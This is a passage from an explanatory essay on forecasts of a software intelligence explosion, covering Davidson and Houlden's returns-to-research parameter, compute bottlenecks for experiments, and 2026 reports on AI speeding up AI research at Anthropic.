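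In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated the total room for improvement at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, assuming that the first AI able to do all AI research would take a training run of 10²⁹ operations. That assumption may already be out of date, because the recent Claude models suggest that such an AI might need only 10²⁶. It would then be only two orders of magnitude behind a person, and the total would fall to between 6 and 12 because developers would have used up some of the room on the way.

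### What the returns parameter means

How quickly AI systems could cover this distance depends on the returns to research, which Davidson and Houlden call r. This is the number of times software quality doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as good.

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems do the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more thinking, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research labour. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, the doublings come at a constant rate. If r is below 1, they slow down but don't stop.

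The model multiplies the time per doubling by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

at each step. Here p allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and sharing the same chips. At the middle value, p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.

| r | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter |

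Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Naam's rule that designing a mind of level N takes N² work corresponds to r = 0.5, which is within their range.

They reached their value of 1.2 for r through a series of adjustments. They started with 1.4, from research on computer vision. They raised this to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because later stages of training add gains. Then they lowered it to 1.7, since the stock of chips would no longer be growing, and finally to 1.2, reasoning that returns get worse as software nears its limits. For this last step they assumed that the limits are about ten orders of magnitude away, so their value for r isn't independent evidence about that distance.

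If r stayed fixed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, the model lowers r steadily until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for about two orders of magnitude and then slows down. Allowing for the uncertainties, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years' worth of AI progress happens in a single year, and about 20% that more than ten years' worth does.

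### Whether experiments need more chips

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue for more than one order of magnitude of improvement. At sixfold a year, that is about 15 months of ordinary progress. Their doubt is about how far the feedback loop would run, not how far away the limit is, since software could have ten orders of magnitude left and still improve slowly if each improvement needed expensive tests.

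Davidson and Houlden's model takes research input to be proportional to √(labour × computing), so a hundred times as much labour on the same chips counts as ten times as much research input. This assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of computing. If every idea needed a full-sized training run to test it, extra researchers would soon have no computing left for their tests.

There is some evidence for each view. AI researchers interviewed for another forecast thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by only 40%, so they evidently expected to make up for much of the loss. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers have to test such ideas on large models to find out which work.

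Some improvements help only at large scale, which may also make estimates of r too high. If past progress came largely from training bigger models with the same few ideas, research effort achieved less than it seems. The Epoch AI essay gives this as a reason to think an explosion less likely. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He gives a made-up example of a design that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Someone who compared models from years apart would credit most of that growth to new research. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes much less in that time. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

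Davidson and Houlden also admit that weaker AI systems may find the easy improvements before any AI can do all the research. The explosion would then begin closer to the limit and with a lower r. When they changed the model so that AI takes over the research gradually, the overall results were similar.

### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

AP (2026) reported that development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's researchers were also unsure how to interpret what they saw.

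The blogger nostalgebraist, in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), suggests that help from AI systems may have contributed little to the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models did so in late 2025. If AI had been speeding up research everywhere, we might expect OpenAI to have accelerated a second time. Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

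The argument about chips would be weaker if AI systems learned to choose experiments better than people do, because better experiments get more out of the same computing. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If he is right, training methods are still some way from their limit.
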